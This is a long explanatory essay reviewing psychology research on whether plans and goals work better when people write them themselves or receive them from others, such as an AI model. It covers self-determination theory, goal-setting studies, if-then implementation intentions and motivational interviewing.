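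Who writes a reminder may matter more when the reminder is brief. *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* (Wheeler and Gabbert, 2017) describes experiments in which people wrote prompts for words they would later have to recall. People recalled about 90% of as many as 600 words when they saw three of their own prompts for each word, but about 17% when someone else had written the three prompts. The advantage shrank considerably as the delay grew, and prompts written for another person worked better for that person than prompts the writers had meant for themselves. A user's own note, such as "blue bag", may bring back a whole plan when the same words from an assistant would not. A reminder that states the full action leaves much less to recall, so its wording should matter less.

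None of these experiments compared self-written and supplied plans both with and without reminders, so they don't show how much of the difference in follow-through comes from memory. For an appointment such as a Tuesday swim, a specific reminder probably removes most of the advantage of having written the plan. A reminder helps less with a plan to pause before answering a partner sharply, because the user can't schedule it for the right moment. The user has to recognise that moment unaided. However, *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* reports that tying a moment to an action in an if-then plan made the moment easier to recall in tests fifteen minutes and two days later.

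## Must a plan come from the person to motivate them?

A reminder helps someone who forgets a planned swim, but it does little for someone who remembers and would rather stay at home. Chi and colleagues attribute part of the lower follow-through on AI-written goals to motivation, because people did not feel the goals were their own. But according to one theory the paper draws on, people can fully endorse a goal that someone else proposed.

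### Autonomy means endorsement

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed *self-determination theory* to explain why people do some things willingly and others grudgingly. According to the theory, motivation and well-being depend on meeting three psychological needs. *Autonomy* is a sense of choice about what one does, *competence* is the ability to get the results one wants, and *relatedness* is acceptance by the people in one's life.

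The theory also ranks people's reasons for acting by how far they endorse them, as Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues (2020) describe in *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain*.

| Type of motivation | Reason for acting | How the returning exerciser might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | None | "I don't see the point of going" |
| External regulation | Pressure or reward from other people | "My doctor will tell me off if I don't" |
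| Introjected regulation | Guilt, self-esteem or a wish for approval | "I'd be ashamed to skip it" |
| Identified regulation | The person values the action or its result | "I want to be able to climb stairs at seventy" |
| Integrated regulation | The action fits the person's identity and core values | "Keeping active is part of who I am" |
| Intrinsic motivation | Interest or enjoyment | "I love being in the water" |

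Psychologists group external and introjected regulation as *controlled motivation*. *Autonomous motivation*, which means acting because one endorses the action, covers identified, integrated and intrinsic motivation. *Internalisation* is the process by which a person comes to endorse a goal that came from outside. They don't have to enjoy pursuing it. A patient may dislike a strict diet that a doctor drew up and still follow it willingly, because they understand its purpose and care about the result. In the theory's terms, that patient acts autonomously even though they didn't write the diet.

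Conversely, the returning exerciser could write the whole plan themselves, but do so because their partner keeps commenting on their weight. Their motivation for it would then be mostly controlled.

Deci, Ryan and their followers recommend helping people internalise a goal by giving a meaningful reason for it, acknowledging how they feel about it, offering real choices and avoiding pressuring language. An assistant could do all of this while still writing the eight-week schedule itself. It could explain why the running intervals don't start until the third week, admit that the first sessions after a year off are often discouraging, offer swimming in place of running, and avoid phrases like "you must".

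Chi and colleagues accept that a goal from outside can become autonomous, and conclude that people mostly did not internalise the AI's goals within two weeks. But their participants had almost none of the recommended support. GPT-5.2 gave no reasons for its choices, nobody could decline a goal or swap it for another, and the software made people copy the text exactly. The researchers also measured ownership and commitment, not autonomous motivation. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would internalise an AI's goals under better conditions.

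### How much does this kind of support change behaviour?

Ntoumanis and colleagues pooled 73 studies, with 30,088 participants, of health programmes based on self-determination theory. Most of the programmes tried to get people to exercise more, eat better or stop smoking, often by training instructors or health staff to be more supportive. These programmes are a reasonable test of internalisation because the organisers usually chose the aim before they met the participants.

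| Outcome | End of programme (g) | Last follow-up (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous motivation | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Controlled motivation | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Health behaviour | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Psychological health | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Physical health | 0.04 | 0.28 |

The programmes made people more willing to act but had no detectable effect on controlled motivation, the feeling of being pressured. The effect on behaviour is larger than the effect on autonomous motivation, which is odd because in Sheeran and Webb's examples, large psychological changes produced smaller changes in action. The figures come from partly different sets of studies, and many programmes also taught people to set goals or solve problems, which could have changed behaviour without raising autonomous motivation. Programmes that raised autonomous motivation more tended to change behaviour more, but this link appeared only after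 the researchers removed one study that showed a strong opposite pattern.

The behaviour figure is also probably too high, because small studies and non-randomised studies tended to report larger effects. In *Self-determination theory interventions for health behavior change*, Sheeran, Wright and colleagues (2020) analysed only randomised trials and found an average effect on behaviour of 0.23 across 65 comparisons. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to about 0.15, which means the average participant in a programme does better than about 56% of the comparison group. Their statistical model did support the theory's account that the programmes worked through autonomous motivation and a sense of competence.

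These effects are much smaller than the gap of about 0.55 in how much people acted on self-written versus AI-written goals. The comparison is rough because people in the health trials' comparison groups often received some support too. Still, an assistant probably wouldn't close the whole gap just by presenting a finished plan more considerately.

It is also hard to say which part of the support matters. Ntoumanis and colleagues looked for 17 techniques in the programmes. Neither offering choices nor giving a reason was associated with a larger change in behaviour. Only expressing confidence that the person could succeed was, most clearly at follow-up. In an earlier review of 74 studies, Gillison and colleagues could not link any single technique to a meaningful change in how well people's needs were met. Reasons and choices may still help. The supportive programmes used on average more than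 seven techniques that their comparison groups lacked, so an analysis across studies had little chance of separating the effect of one from another.

The finding about confidence suggests that autonomy may not be the most important of the three needs. Ntoumanis and colleagues summarise an older pooled analysis of mostly non-experimental studies, in which a sense of competence predicted autonomous motivation more strongly (0.35) than a sense of autonomy (0.13). For the returning exerciser, a plan that looks manageable may help as much as one that feels freely chosen. Well-structured help could in principle make a plan look manageable, but the participants who received GPT-5.2's goals felt less capable of achieving them.

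### Choosing among someone else's options

Experiments on choice can isolate one part of autonomy better than studies of whole health programmes can. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, pooled 41 studies of children and adults. People who had a choice were more intrinsically motivated, tried harder, performed better and felt more competent.

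The detailed results fit planning less well. Choices unrelated to the substance of a learning task raised intrinsic motivation more than choices between activities or between versions of a task. The effect was also stronger when people made two to four choices in a row. Perhaps a trivial choice gives people a feeling of control without much thought, whereas choosing between swimming and running takes some effort and they might get it wrong.

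A substantive choice between ready-made options can still help. Patall, Cooper and Wynn (2010) compared school students who chose between two homework assignments with students who had no choice. Both assignments covered the same content and were moderately difficult. Students given a choice found the homework more interesting, felt more competent, scored higher on the end-of-unit test, and tended to complete more of the work. They had written neither assignment, much like a user who picks from an assistant's options.

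Choosing can also lower motivation. *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* used a physically tiring task disguised as a video game, and varied both the effort required and how much control players had over it. The results suggested that people need actual control over how hard they will have to work, and that a choice which only looks like control does little for them. Asking the exerciser to pick a name for a fixed schedule of hard runs would give them no control over the effort.

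The ENGAGE trial tested how choosing a goal affects everyday walking. The Penn Center for Digital Health recruited 500 adults from lower-income neighbourhoods in and around Philadelphia who had heart or artery disease or a raised risk of it. One group only wore step trackers, and four others also played a game built around daily step goals. The game groups differed in whether people chose their goal or were assigned one, and in whether they aimed for the full goal at once or worked up to it.

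In the walking trial described in Penn Medicine's *Choosing personal exercise goals then tackling them immediately is key*, people who chose their own goal and started on it immediately increased their steps the most. In the eight weeks after the trial's game ended, they averaged only three steps fewer than during it. Choice alone did not produce this result, since people who chose a goal but approached it gradually did not stand out. Steps also rose in the other groups, including the one without a game. The researchers had already decided that everyone would walk more, so participants could choose only how much.

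### Goals that fit and goals that feel like one's own

The students in Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot's studies had far more freedom. In *Not All Personal Goals Are Personal* (1998) and *Goal Striving, Need Satisfaction, and Longitudinal Well-Being* (1999), the two psychologists asked students to list personal goals and rate how far they pursued each for external, introjected, identified and intrinsic reasons. They combined the ratings into a score for *self-concordance*, which is how well a goal fits a person's lasting interests and values:

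self-concordance = (identified + intrinsic) − (external + introjected)

A student who rates the four reasons for a goal of regular exercise as 7 for identified, 6 for intrinsic, 2 for external and 3 for introjected gets a score of 8 (7 + 6 − 2 − 3). A student who wants to exercise mainly to please a parent would get a negative score for the same goal.

Students put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals and made more progress on them, and achieving these goals did more for their well-being. Students who pursued goals under pressure also started with strong intentions, but their effort tended not to last. One reason people don't always act on their intentions may be that guilt can lead them to make a resolution without motivating them enough to keep it.

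The evidence is correlational, and the students rated their own reasons and, mostly, their own progress. The students had named all the goals themselves, yet some still fitted them poorly, so writing a goal doesn't guarantee that it suits the writer. An AI that knew someone well might propose a goal that suited them better than their own first idea. No one has shown that current assistants can do this reliably, and a trial of an AI career coach found no distinctive effect on self-concordance.

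Psychological ownership is a separate matter. Someone can feel that a dull plan to do the ironing on Sundays is entirely theirs, while a goal that expresses their deepest values may still feel imposed because of how it arrived. Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks set out the theory in *Toward a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations* (2001), and proposed that the feeling grows in three ways:

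- controlling the thing, for instance by deciding which days to swim;
- investing oneself in it, through time, effort or ideas;
- coming to know it closely, including why it takes the form it does.

Chi and colleagues argue that writing a goal involves all three and that receiving one from an AI involves none. This is a fair description of their experiment. Participants who retyped the goals made only a clerical effort and put nothing of themselves into the text. Research they cite on AI-assisted writing is consistent with their argument, since people felt more ownership of an AI's text when they had written a longer and more detailed prompt for it.

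Pierce and colleagues, however, were writing about employees, who can come to regard a job, a machine or a project that somebody else created as theirs by working with it for months. In principle, a user could come to feel that a supplied schedule is theirs in the same way, by following it, learning which parts work and adjusting the rest, but not if they abandon it in the first week. The participants in the goals experiment felt no more ownership of the AI's goals after two weeks, but many of them had done little about those goals, so they had little chance to develop ownership through use.

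### What the IKEA effect leaves open

The best-known experiments on effort and value are in *The IKEA Effect* (2012), by Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely. In one, some people assembled a plain flat-pack storage box, while others inspected an identical box that was already assembled. The builders offered an average of 78 cents to keep the box, and the others offered 48 cents. In another experiment, people folded paper cranes and frogs. They offered about 23 cents for their own work, close to the 27 cents that people offered for origami by experts. Other people would pay only about 5 cents for the same amateur work.

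The folders overrated their amateurish work, much as people may overrate a vague goal of their own. The box assemblers followed printed instructions and all made the same box, yet they still valued the boxes more for having built them. Some kinds of effort therefore seem to make people value a result more even when they have no creative control over it. Finishing also mattered, because people who were stopped before the last steps offered 59 cents for their boxes, while people who finished offered $1.46. If this finding extends to plans, an assistant that asks a series of questions and leaves the user with half a plan may lose the benefit of the user's effort.

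It is uncertain whether valuing a plan more makes people follow it, because the researchers only measured what people would pay for their boxes immediately after building them. They did not record whether the builders used their boxes more, or for longer. A person can be fond of a plan and never carry it out, or might cling to a poor one because they made it. Chi and colleagues mention one finding about later action. People completed more daily tasks when a reminder played in their own recorded voice than when they heard a generic alert. But hearing your own voice is different from making your own plan, and the recording may simply catch people's attention better.

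### Assigned goals often work

Research on workplace goals, which managers have long assigned to employees, seems to weaken the case for self-made plans. Gary Latham and James Baldes described one example in *The "Practical Significance" of Locke's Theory of Goal Setting* (1975). Drivers at an American logging company were loading their trucks to only about 60% of the legal weight limit. The company assigned them a goal of 94%, and loads rose to around 90% and stayed high for months. The drivers had not set the goal themselves and received no extra pay for meeting it.

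Psychologists went on to argue about whether workers do better when they help set their goals. Latham found in several studies that they did not, as long as the jointly set and assigned goals were equally difficult. Miriam Erez found that taking part increased people's commitment and performance. Each had good evidence from earlier studies, according to *It was science at its best*, a retrospective published by SIOP, the American society for industrial and organisational psychologists. The two agreed to settle the question by designing experiments together, with Edwin Locke, a founder of goal-setting theory, as mediator. First, each systematically searched the other's studies for differences in method.

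Latham, Erez and Locke published the results in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from how the experimenters had presented the assigned goals. Erez's had tended to state the goal curtly without explaining it, while Latham's had given the reason for it and encouraged people to think they could reach it. The three researchers called these approaches "tell" and "tell and sell". People who received a curt instruction were less committed and performed worse than people who had helped to set their goal. When the experimenter gave a reason, assigned goals worked about as well as jointly set ones. Other differences in procedure also contributed to the disagreement.

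This is strong evidence because neither side could blame the other's methods and both had taken a position on the outcome. It agrees with self-determination theory, which holds that a meaningful reason helps people internalise a goal. In the pooled health programmes, giving a reason was associated with larger gains in psychological health but not with more change in behaviour. However, those programmes differed in many other ways, whereas Latham, Erez and Locke deliberately varied the presentation.

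Later reviews mostly support Latham on the size of the effect. In *Participation's Effects on Performance and Satisfaction* (1994), John Wagner reanalysed earlier reviews and concluded that taking part in decisions improves performance and satisfaction, but on average by so little that its practical value is doubtful. In *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (2017), Tracy Epton, Sinead Currie and Christopher Armitage pooled 384 effects and found that setting a goal had an average effect of 0.34. Goals worked best when they were difficult, public or shared by a group. The reviewers did not list who had set the goal among the features that made a difference.

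In a later experiment, *Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Participation* (1994), Latham, Dawn Winters and Locke separated setting a goal from planning how to reach it. Helping to set the goal did not improve people's performance, but working out strategies with others did, partly because they found better methods and partly because they became more confident. On this evidence, an assistant would do more good by working with the exerciser on the obstacles to three weekly sessions than by asking whether the goal should be three or four.

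### Does goal-setting theory assume that people set their own goals?

Chi and colleagues claim that the benefits of a specific goal disappear when people don't set it themselves. They are wrong, however, that researchers developed classical goal-setting theory on the unspoken assumption that people set their own goals. Experimenters and managers assigned many of the goals on which Locke and Latham built the theory, and the paper's own literature review notes that Locke and Latham distinguish self-set, jointly set and assigned goals.

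The argument is more convincing a few lines later, where the researchers write of goals that people *endorse* instead of goals they *set*. In goal-setting theory, the benefits of a goal have always depended on commitment. Latham and Erez's experiments showed how easily a curt instruction can undermine commitment, and people were clearly less committed to GPT-5.2's goals than to their own. The GPT-5.2 experiment therefore illustrates a condition that was already part of the theory.

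Still, the workplace results may not apply directly to personal plans. A truck driver has a supervisor, workmates and a record of every load, while someone exercising on an assistant's schedule has none of these and can ignore the schedule without anyone noticing. Experimental tasks often last less than an hour, so enthusiasm has little time to fade. The assigned goals also mostly concerned how much of an existing task to do, whereas GPT-5.2 told people what to want from the coming year. A stranger's suggestion carries much less authority on that question.

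The workplace evidence is a closer match for the returning exerciser, who has already chosen a goal. An unfit person probably doesn't know how quickly they can safely build up to running for half an hour, so specific outside advice can tell them something new. Chi and colleagues suggest that in personal matters such detail tells people nothing they did not already know, which may be true of what they value.

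People also received GPT-5.2's goals in a way that was closer to Erez's curt instruction than to Latham's explanation. Researchers could rerun the experiment and have the model tie each goal to something the person had written, explain its reasoning and offer an alternative. That would show how much of the gap in action comes from AI authorship and how much from the way the goals were delivered.

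## Does it matter who writes an if-then plan?

The returning exerciser may fully agree with the goal of exercising three times a week and still go straight home on Tuesday. An *implementation intention* is a plan for that moment, written as an if-then sentence that ties a specific situation to a specific action. Researchers have tested such plans hundreds of times. Because the plans are short, they can give some people a ready-made one and ask others to write their own.

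"I want to exercise three times a week" leaves open when the exerciser will go and what they will do if something gets in the way. They could add three if-then plans:

- If I am leaving work on a Tuesday or Thursday, then I will walk straight to the pool.
- If I have finished breakfast on a Saturday, then I will pack my swimming things and go to the pool.
- If work runs late or the pool is shut, then I will walk for twenty minutes from my front door.

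The last plan is the fallback. Each "if" describes something the exerciser will almost certainly notice. "If I have some free time" would be much weaker, because it is rarely obvious when free time has started.

### How the plan works

Naming a situation in advance makes people quicker to notice it. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which half of the participants planned how to collect a coupon from a nearby room, while the other half planned how to spend it. In a seemingly unrelated word-recognition task, people who had planned the collection recognised words about the route, such as "corridor", faster than the others did. 80% of them later collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the others.

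The plan also links the situation to the action, so people deliberate less before starting. Gollwitzer (2014), in *Weakness of the will*, calls this "strategic automaticity". The person decides once, in advance, and the situation then triggers the action much as it would trigger a habit. The exerciser who decides on Sunday to swim on Tuesday doesn't have to decide again at the office door when tired. Patients recovering from joint replacement who had made if-then plans for resuming everyday activities were active again about two and a half weeks sooner than patients who had not, although both groups were equally keen to resume them.

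If-then plans seem to work without making people much more motivated. In a meta-analysis that Prestwich and colleagues cite, the plans barely changed how strongly people intended to act or how capable they felt (an effect size of 0.10 for both). This matters for who writes the plan, because much of the case against finished plans concerns ownership and commitment. If a plan works by linking a situation to an action, one written by someone else might work as well as one the person wrote, provided the person already wants the result.

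The same mechanism could help someone who wants to stop answering their partner sharply, where a phone reminder is of little use. With the plan "If my partner criticises me, then I will take a breath before I answer", the criticism itself is the reminder. Prestwich and colleagues report an average effect of 0.91 across 21 studies of if-then plans aimed at controlling emotions.

### How much the plans help

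In *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997) asked 111 female students at the University of Munich to name two projects they meant to finish over the Christmas break, one easy and one difficult. The difficult projects included writing a term paper and settling a conflict with a boyfriend. For about two-thirds of the difficult projects, the students had already committed to a time and place to start. They completed difficult projects about three times as often when they had such a plan. The researchers had expected plans to help difficult projects less than easy ones, if anything, but plans made no clear difference to the easy projects.

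Students were also more likely to have made plans for projects that mattered more to them and felt closer to completion, so the plans may not have caused the difference. Gollwitzer and Brandstatter therefore ran an experiment. They assigned all the students the same difficult project and told half of them to form implementation intentions for it. The benefit was similar. Gollwitzer later concluded from the wider literature that it doesn't seem to matter whether people set a goal themselves or are assigned one.

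In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of 0.65, which later reviews often quote. Prestwich and colleagues defend this figure on three grounds. Nearly half of the studies were unpublished, and these found effects as large as the published ones. Randomised experiments (0.65) and correlational studies (0.70) gave similar results. The effect was also about the same when researchers recorded what people did (0.67) as when people reported it themselves (0.63).

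A later, much larger review suggests that 0.65 is too high. Across 642 tests, it found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) reports that the review found strong evidence of publication bias, and that correcting for it reduced the overall effect from 0.36 to 0.15. The corrected effect is about the same as that of health programmes based on self-determination theory, though an if-then plan takes minutes to make and a programme can take months.

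For exercise, Prestwich and colleagues cite one meta-analysis with an average effect of 0.30 and another with 0.24 at follow-up. Studies that followed people for three to six months tended to find smaller effects than studies that lasted a few weeks. Based on these figures, if-then plans are an easy aid for someone returning to exercise, but they usually won't determine whether that person keeps swimming until the spring.

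### What makes a plan stronger

The review of 642 tests found that plans had larger effects when they used the if-then format, when people were highly motivated to reach the goal, and when people rehearsed the plan. None of these conditions depends on who wrote the plan.

One experiment suggests that a plan's wording matters. Gabriele Oettingen and colleagues asked people to do arithmetic tasks on their computers every Wednesday morning for four weeks, at a time they chose. Some completed a plain statement that they would do the tasks on Wednesday at that time, while others completed a sentence that began "If it is Wednesday at" and ended with the tasks. The if-then group started about an hour and a half from their chosen time on average, and the other group about eight hours from it. A dietary study by Chapman, Armitage and Norman (2009), *Comparing implementation intention interventions*,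 found a smaller difference. Young adults who made if-then plans increased their fruit and vegetable intake by 0.50 portions, compared with 0.31 for those who made looser plans and 0.01 for a control group.

Motivation matters because an if-then plan does little without a goal. Prestwich and colleagues describe a study in which if-then plans increased the amount of independent work students did, but only among those who strongly intended to do it. Findings conflict on which kind of motivation helps most. One team found that the plans worked best for goals that fitted people's own interests and values, while another found that they worked best for goals that did not.

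People usually rehearse a plan by repeating it to themselves. In most of the studies of children that Breitwieser and Reinelt reviewed, the child repeated the plan, often three times, or wrote it down.

Gollwitzer reports that if-then plans became less effective when researchers added a clause about why the person was doing it. His explanation is that thinking about reasons brings back the deliberation that the plan was supposed to make unnecessary. Research on assigned goals found that people accept them more readily when given a reason, so an assistant might do best to discuss a user's reasons for exercising before making the plan and leave them out of the plan itself.

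### Supplied plans against self-written ones

In a 2009 randomised trial, Christopher Armitage tested whether it matters who writes an if-then plan. Some adults from the general population wrote their own plans for drinking less, and others received a plan from the experimenter. Prestwich and colleagues count both versions among the successful uses of if-then plans. They also report that in this trial better plans were associated with lower alcohol intake. A good plan here names a specific situation and a specific response, and a supplied plan can do this as well as a self-written one.

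A trial with patients taking antibiotics made the same comparison and found no benefit from either kind of plan. Patients were about equally likely to finish their tablets whether they wrote their own plan, received one or were in one of the two control groups. The researchers suggested that this was because the courses were short, averaging less than a week, and the patients were already highly motivated. This explanation fits the Munich finding that plans help mainly with difficult goals, but it means the trial can't show which kind of plan is better.

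Comparing results across studies is a poor way to tell whether it matters who writes the plan. Laboratory experimenters usually give people a plan, while researchers in everyday settings usually ask people to write their own. If supplied plans appear to work better, the reason may be that laboratory tasks, such as pressing a key at the right moment, are easier than everyday goals, such as giving up smoking.

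The same problem affects the best evidence on children. In a preregistered meta-analysis, Breitwieser and Reinelt pooled 42 studies with 12,957 children and found an average effect of 0.31, which fell to 0.18 when they removed outliers. The experimenter supplied the plan in 33 of the 52 comparisons, the children wrote their own in 14, and the children chose from examples in five. When the two most influential studies were left out, supplied plans tended to do better than self-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

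Most of these studies used laboratory tasks and measured the result within a day. In one task, children had to avoid pressing a key when they heard a tone. The experimenter knew exactly when the tone would come and what the child should do, so the child had no useful knowledge to add. An assistant planning someone's week knows much less than the experimenter did. It doesn't know, for example, when the person leaves work or whether their mother calls on Thursday evenings.

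Two of the studies in which children wrote their own plans also assessed the quality of those plans. In both, only good plans helped. This suggests that self-written plans can do worse than supplied ones because many are poor, not because writing one's own plan is harmful.

### People often write weak plans

Adults also have trouble writing if-then plans. Prestwich and colleagues cite a trial in which only 63% of the people asked to plan their attendance at an antenatal screening made a plan. In a trial on physical activity, about 70% wrote a specific if-then plan as instructed, and in one on condom use only 18% did. Some of those who didn't may have found the subject awkward or skipped the question at the end of a long questionnaire. Even so, an assistant that only asks "When will you do it?" can't assume the user will reply with a usable plan.

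A specific plan can still be unhelpful. Plans of the form "If I am bored, then I will not eat crisps" have led people to eat more unhealthy snacks, while plans to eat something healthier instead have worked better. Other plans include too little to meet the goal. Prestwich and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to exercise five times a week but plans only runs on Saturday and Sunday. A person or program that reads the plan can spot both faults without knowing much about whoever wrote it.

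An outsider will find it harder to identify the right situation. In a study of snacking, if-then plans that named a motive for eating, such as boredom, did better than a control condition, but plans that named a place, such as home, did not. The researchers concluded that plans work best when they address a person's own reasons for eating badly. A plan about boredom will do little for someone who snacks when lonely, even if an expert wrote it well.

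### Choosing from a list

Help sheets divide the work between the expert and the user. *The role of neuropsychological mechanisms in implementation intentions to reduce alcohol consumption* describes a single sheet with ten tempting situations in one column and ten possible responses in the other. People in the planning group link particular situations to particular responses. People in the control group get the same sheet but only tick the situations and responses that apply to them.

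The situations and responses can be quite general. *Randomized Controlled Trial of a Volitional Help Sheet to Encourage Weight Loss* gives the example "if I am tempted to eat when I am depressed (or down)". The user could link this situation to doing something other than eating when they need to relax. An expert wrote all the options, but the user decides which temptation matters and what to do about it.

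Both groups read the same text and think about how it applies to them, so any difference in behaviour must come from making the links. Prestwich and colleagues report that help sheets have increased physical activity and reduced drinking, binge drinking and smoking. They recommend the sheets particularly for people who are bad at planning, who also seem to gain more from if-then plans.

These trials show that people can benefit from a plan in somebody else's words, but not that users need to make the links themselves, because no group received a sheet on which an expert had already drawn them. That comparison would be the most useful for designing an assistant, which could either let the exerciser choose from a list of fallbacks or choose one itself.

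Breitwieser and Reinelt found some support for structured help with writing plans. When they again excluded the two most influential studies, plans worked better if children filled in a prepared planning sheet than if they completed a standard if-then sentence, but only four studies used such sheets. Help from the experimenter during planning made no detectable difference.

### Planning prompts outside the laboratory

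Field experiments have recorded how people behave when an organisation prompts them to make a plan and they supply the details. For *Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates* (2011), Katherine Milkman and colleagues worked with a large American company that offered its employees free flu vaccinations. All eligible employees received a letter with the times and places of the clinics. Some letters also had a space for employees to write the date they planned to go, and others had a space for the date and time.

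Of the employees who received the plain letter, 33.1% got vaccinated. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among those asked to write a date and time, and 1.5 points higher among those asked for a date alone, though the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. The company supplied the options and employees chose among them, much as with a help sheet, and asking for a more specific choice seems to have raised the vaccination rate more.

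Exercise has proved harder to increase with plans. In *The limits of simple implementation intentions* (2018), Mariana Carrera and colleagues studied 877 members of a private gym. One group chose the days and times they intended to visit over the next two weeks, while a control group recorded the exercise they had done in the previous two weeks. Choosing the times had little effect on how often people went to the gym.

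Members wrote these plans themselves, so self-authorship was clearly not enough. An employee has to follow a vaccination plan only once, while a gym member has to act on the plan repeatedly and can tell themselves that tomorrow will do just as well. The gym plans were also lists of times rather than if-then sentences, and they included no fallback for a missed session. The exerciser's plan for swimming is better in both respects, but the gym result is still a reason not to expect much from a timetable, whoever writes it.

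Two large trials of bowel cancer screening had different results. In one, with nearly 30,000 adults aged 50 to 74, prompting people to form if-then plans increased screening. In the other, with more than 23,000 invitations, researchers printed three ready-made plans in a leaflet. Of the people who received the leaflet, 39.7% returned the test kit, compared with 40.4% of those who did not receive it.

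Readers of the leaflet didn't have to do anything with the plans, and many may never have taken them in. The researchers also thought the test kit itself may have put people off. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that people ignore plans they didn't write. In the laboratory, by contrast, people who receive a plan usually have to repeat it or copy it out. An assistant's finished plan is like the leaflet if the user skims it and closes the window.

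### Which parts someone else can supply

An assistant can safely supply the if-then wording, which helps and requires no knowledge of the user. The evidence also supports having the assistant list likely obstacles and workable responses, and check whether a draft plan is specific and sufficient for the goal. People often get these parts wrong when they plan alone.

The user is usually the better source for the "if". Someone planning to exercise knows that their Tuesday evenings are free and that a bad day at work tends to keep them at home. This advantage comes more from what the user knows than from writing the plan themselves, so an assistant with access to their calendar could reasonably suggest a time. Without asking, it would have a harder time learning that the real obstacle is embarrassment in the changing room.

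Either the user or the assistant can choose the action. Armitage's trial suggests that people can carry out a response somebody else chose, and an expert may know a safer or more effective one. But the user still has to absorb the plan, for instance by choosing the fallback from a list or repeating the final sentence.

Good wording doesn't make up for a goal the person doesn't want. People who retyped GPT-5.2's goals had in a sense rehearsed them, but were still not very committed to them. If-then plans for those goals would probably have helped the few who had adopted them and done little for the rest. For someone who already wants to swim three times a week, there is no good evidence that a short if-then plan works less well because an expert wrote it. The same may not be true of an eight-week schedule, which contains dozens of such decisions that the user is left to remember and rehearse.

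## What does motivational interviewing show about giving advice?

The returning exerciser has already decided to exercise, but many people who bring a problem to an assistant are still undecided. An if-then plan does little for someone who isn't sure they want the result. *Motivational interviewing* is a style of counselling for people in this position. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it, at first for problem drinking, and it includes a good deal of guidance on when counsellors should hold back their advice.

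### Being in two minds

The method starts from *ambivalence*, which means wanting to change and wanting to stay the same. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government manual for counsellors, treats ambivalence as normal and says that ambivalence, rather than a lack of knowledge or skill, often holds people back. Ambivalent clients make statements in favour of changing, such as "I slept better when I was swimming", which are called *change talk*. They also make statements in favour of staying the same, such as "I'm worn out by the evening", which are called *sustain talk*.

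Counsellors who hear a problem usually want to solve it at once. Great Lakes ATTC's *Key Concepts in Motivational Interviewing (MI)*, a handout for practitioners, calls this urge the "righting reflex" and warns that it doesn't motivate ambivalent people. They already know the arguments on both sides, so when a counsellor argues for change, they tend to argue against it. Counsellors using motivational interviewing try to get the client to make the case for change, on the theory that people are more easily persuaded by what they hear themselves say.

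Counsellors rely on four skills. *Open questions* invite more than a yes or no. *Affirmations* recognise a strength or an effort, preferably in a sentence about "you" rather than the counsellor's approval. *Reflections* restate what the client said or, if more complex, offer a guess at what the client meant, which the client can confirm or correct. *Summaries* draw the main points together. SAMHSA advises following each open question with at least two reflections, so that the conversation doesn't become an interrogation.

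In motivational interviewing, planning comes last. The counsellor first builds a working relationship, then agrees with the client on what to talk about, then draws out the client's reasons for change. They turn to a plan only when the client seems ready, for example because the client has begun to speak more in favour of change than against it, or has started asking how to change.

### The same conversation twice

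Suppose the exerciser is still undecided and writes: "I know I should start exercising again, but I'm worn out when I get home."

An assistant that gives advice too early might suggest exercising before work and attach an eight-week schedule. The user replies that they have never been a morning person. The assistant proposes lunchtime, but the user says the office has no showers. The assistant points out that a twenty-minute walk doesn't require a shower and is good for the heart. "I know all that," the user writes, "but this just isn't a good time." Every suggestion was reasonable, but the user has spent the whole conversation explaining why they can't exercise.

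An assistant using motivational interviewing might begin with a reflection: "Part of you misses it, and by the evening you have nothing left." The user agrees and adds that they slept better when they swam. The assistant asks what else was different then. The user remembers being less irritable at home and says that Saturday mornings were never a problem. The assistant responds with an affirmation: "You kept that up for two years in the same job." It then sums up both the tiredness and the better sleep, and asks what, if anything, the user would like to do. The user says, "I could start with Saturdays," which gives them something to plan.

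### Advice with permission

Motivational interviewing doesn't forbid advice. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, list *unsolicited* advice among the things a counsellor should avoid, alongside confrontation and warnings. Counsellors learn to give advice in three steps:

1. Ask what the person already knows, or would like to know.
2. Ask permission, then offer a small amount of information.
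3. Ask what they make of it.

The assistant could ask the exerciser what they know about building up again after a year off. If they know to start gently but not how gently, the assistant could ask whether they would like a suggestion. If they say yes, it could recommend starting with shorter, easier sessions than their old ones and lengthening them over several weeks, then ask how that would fit with Saturday mornings.

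Asking first what the user already knows saves them from hearing it again and can expose a mistaken belief. Asking permission makes the advice easy to refuse. Asking afterward what the user thinks of the advice reveals whether it fits and leaves the decision with them, which matters because people can endorse an idea that came from somebody else. Someone who asks for a schedule has in effect already given permission. An assistant shouldn't wait for permission to mention a danger. If the user says that climbing stairs gives them chest pain, it should tell them to see a doctor before they train.

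### Does the method change what people do?

The best summary for exercise is *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes* (Zhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 97 randomised trials with 27,811 adults. Programmes that included motivational interviewing raised total physical activity by 0.45 standard deviations more than the comparison, or about 1,300 extra steps a day. The effect was 0.35 standard deviations among people not selected for a health condition, who are more like the returning exerciser.

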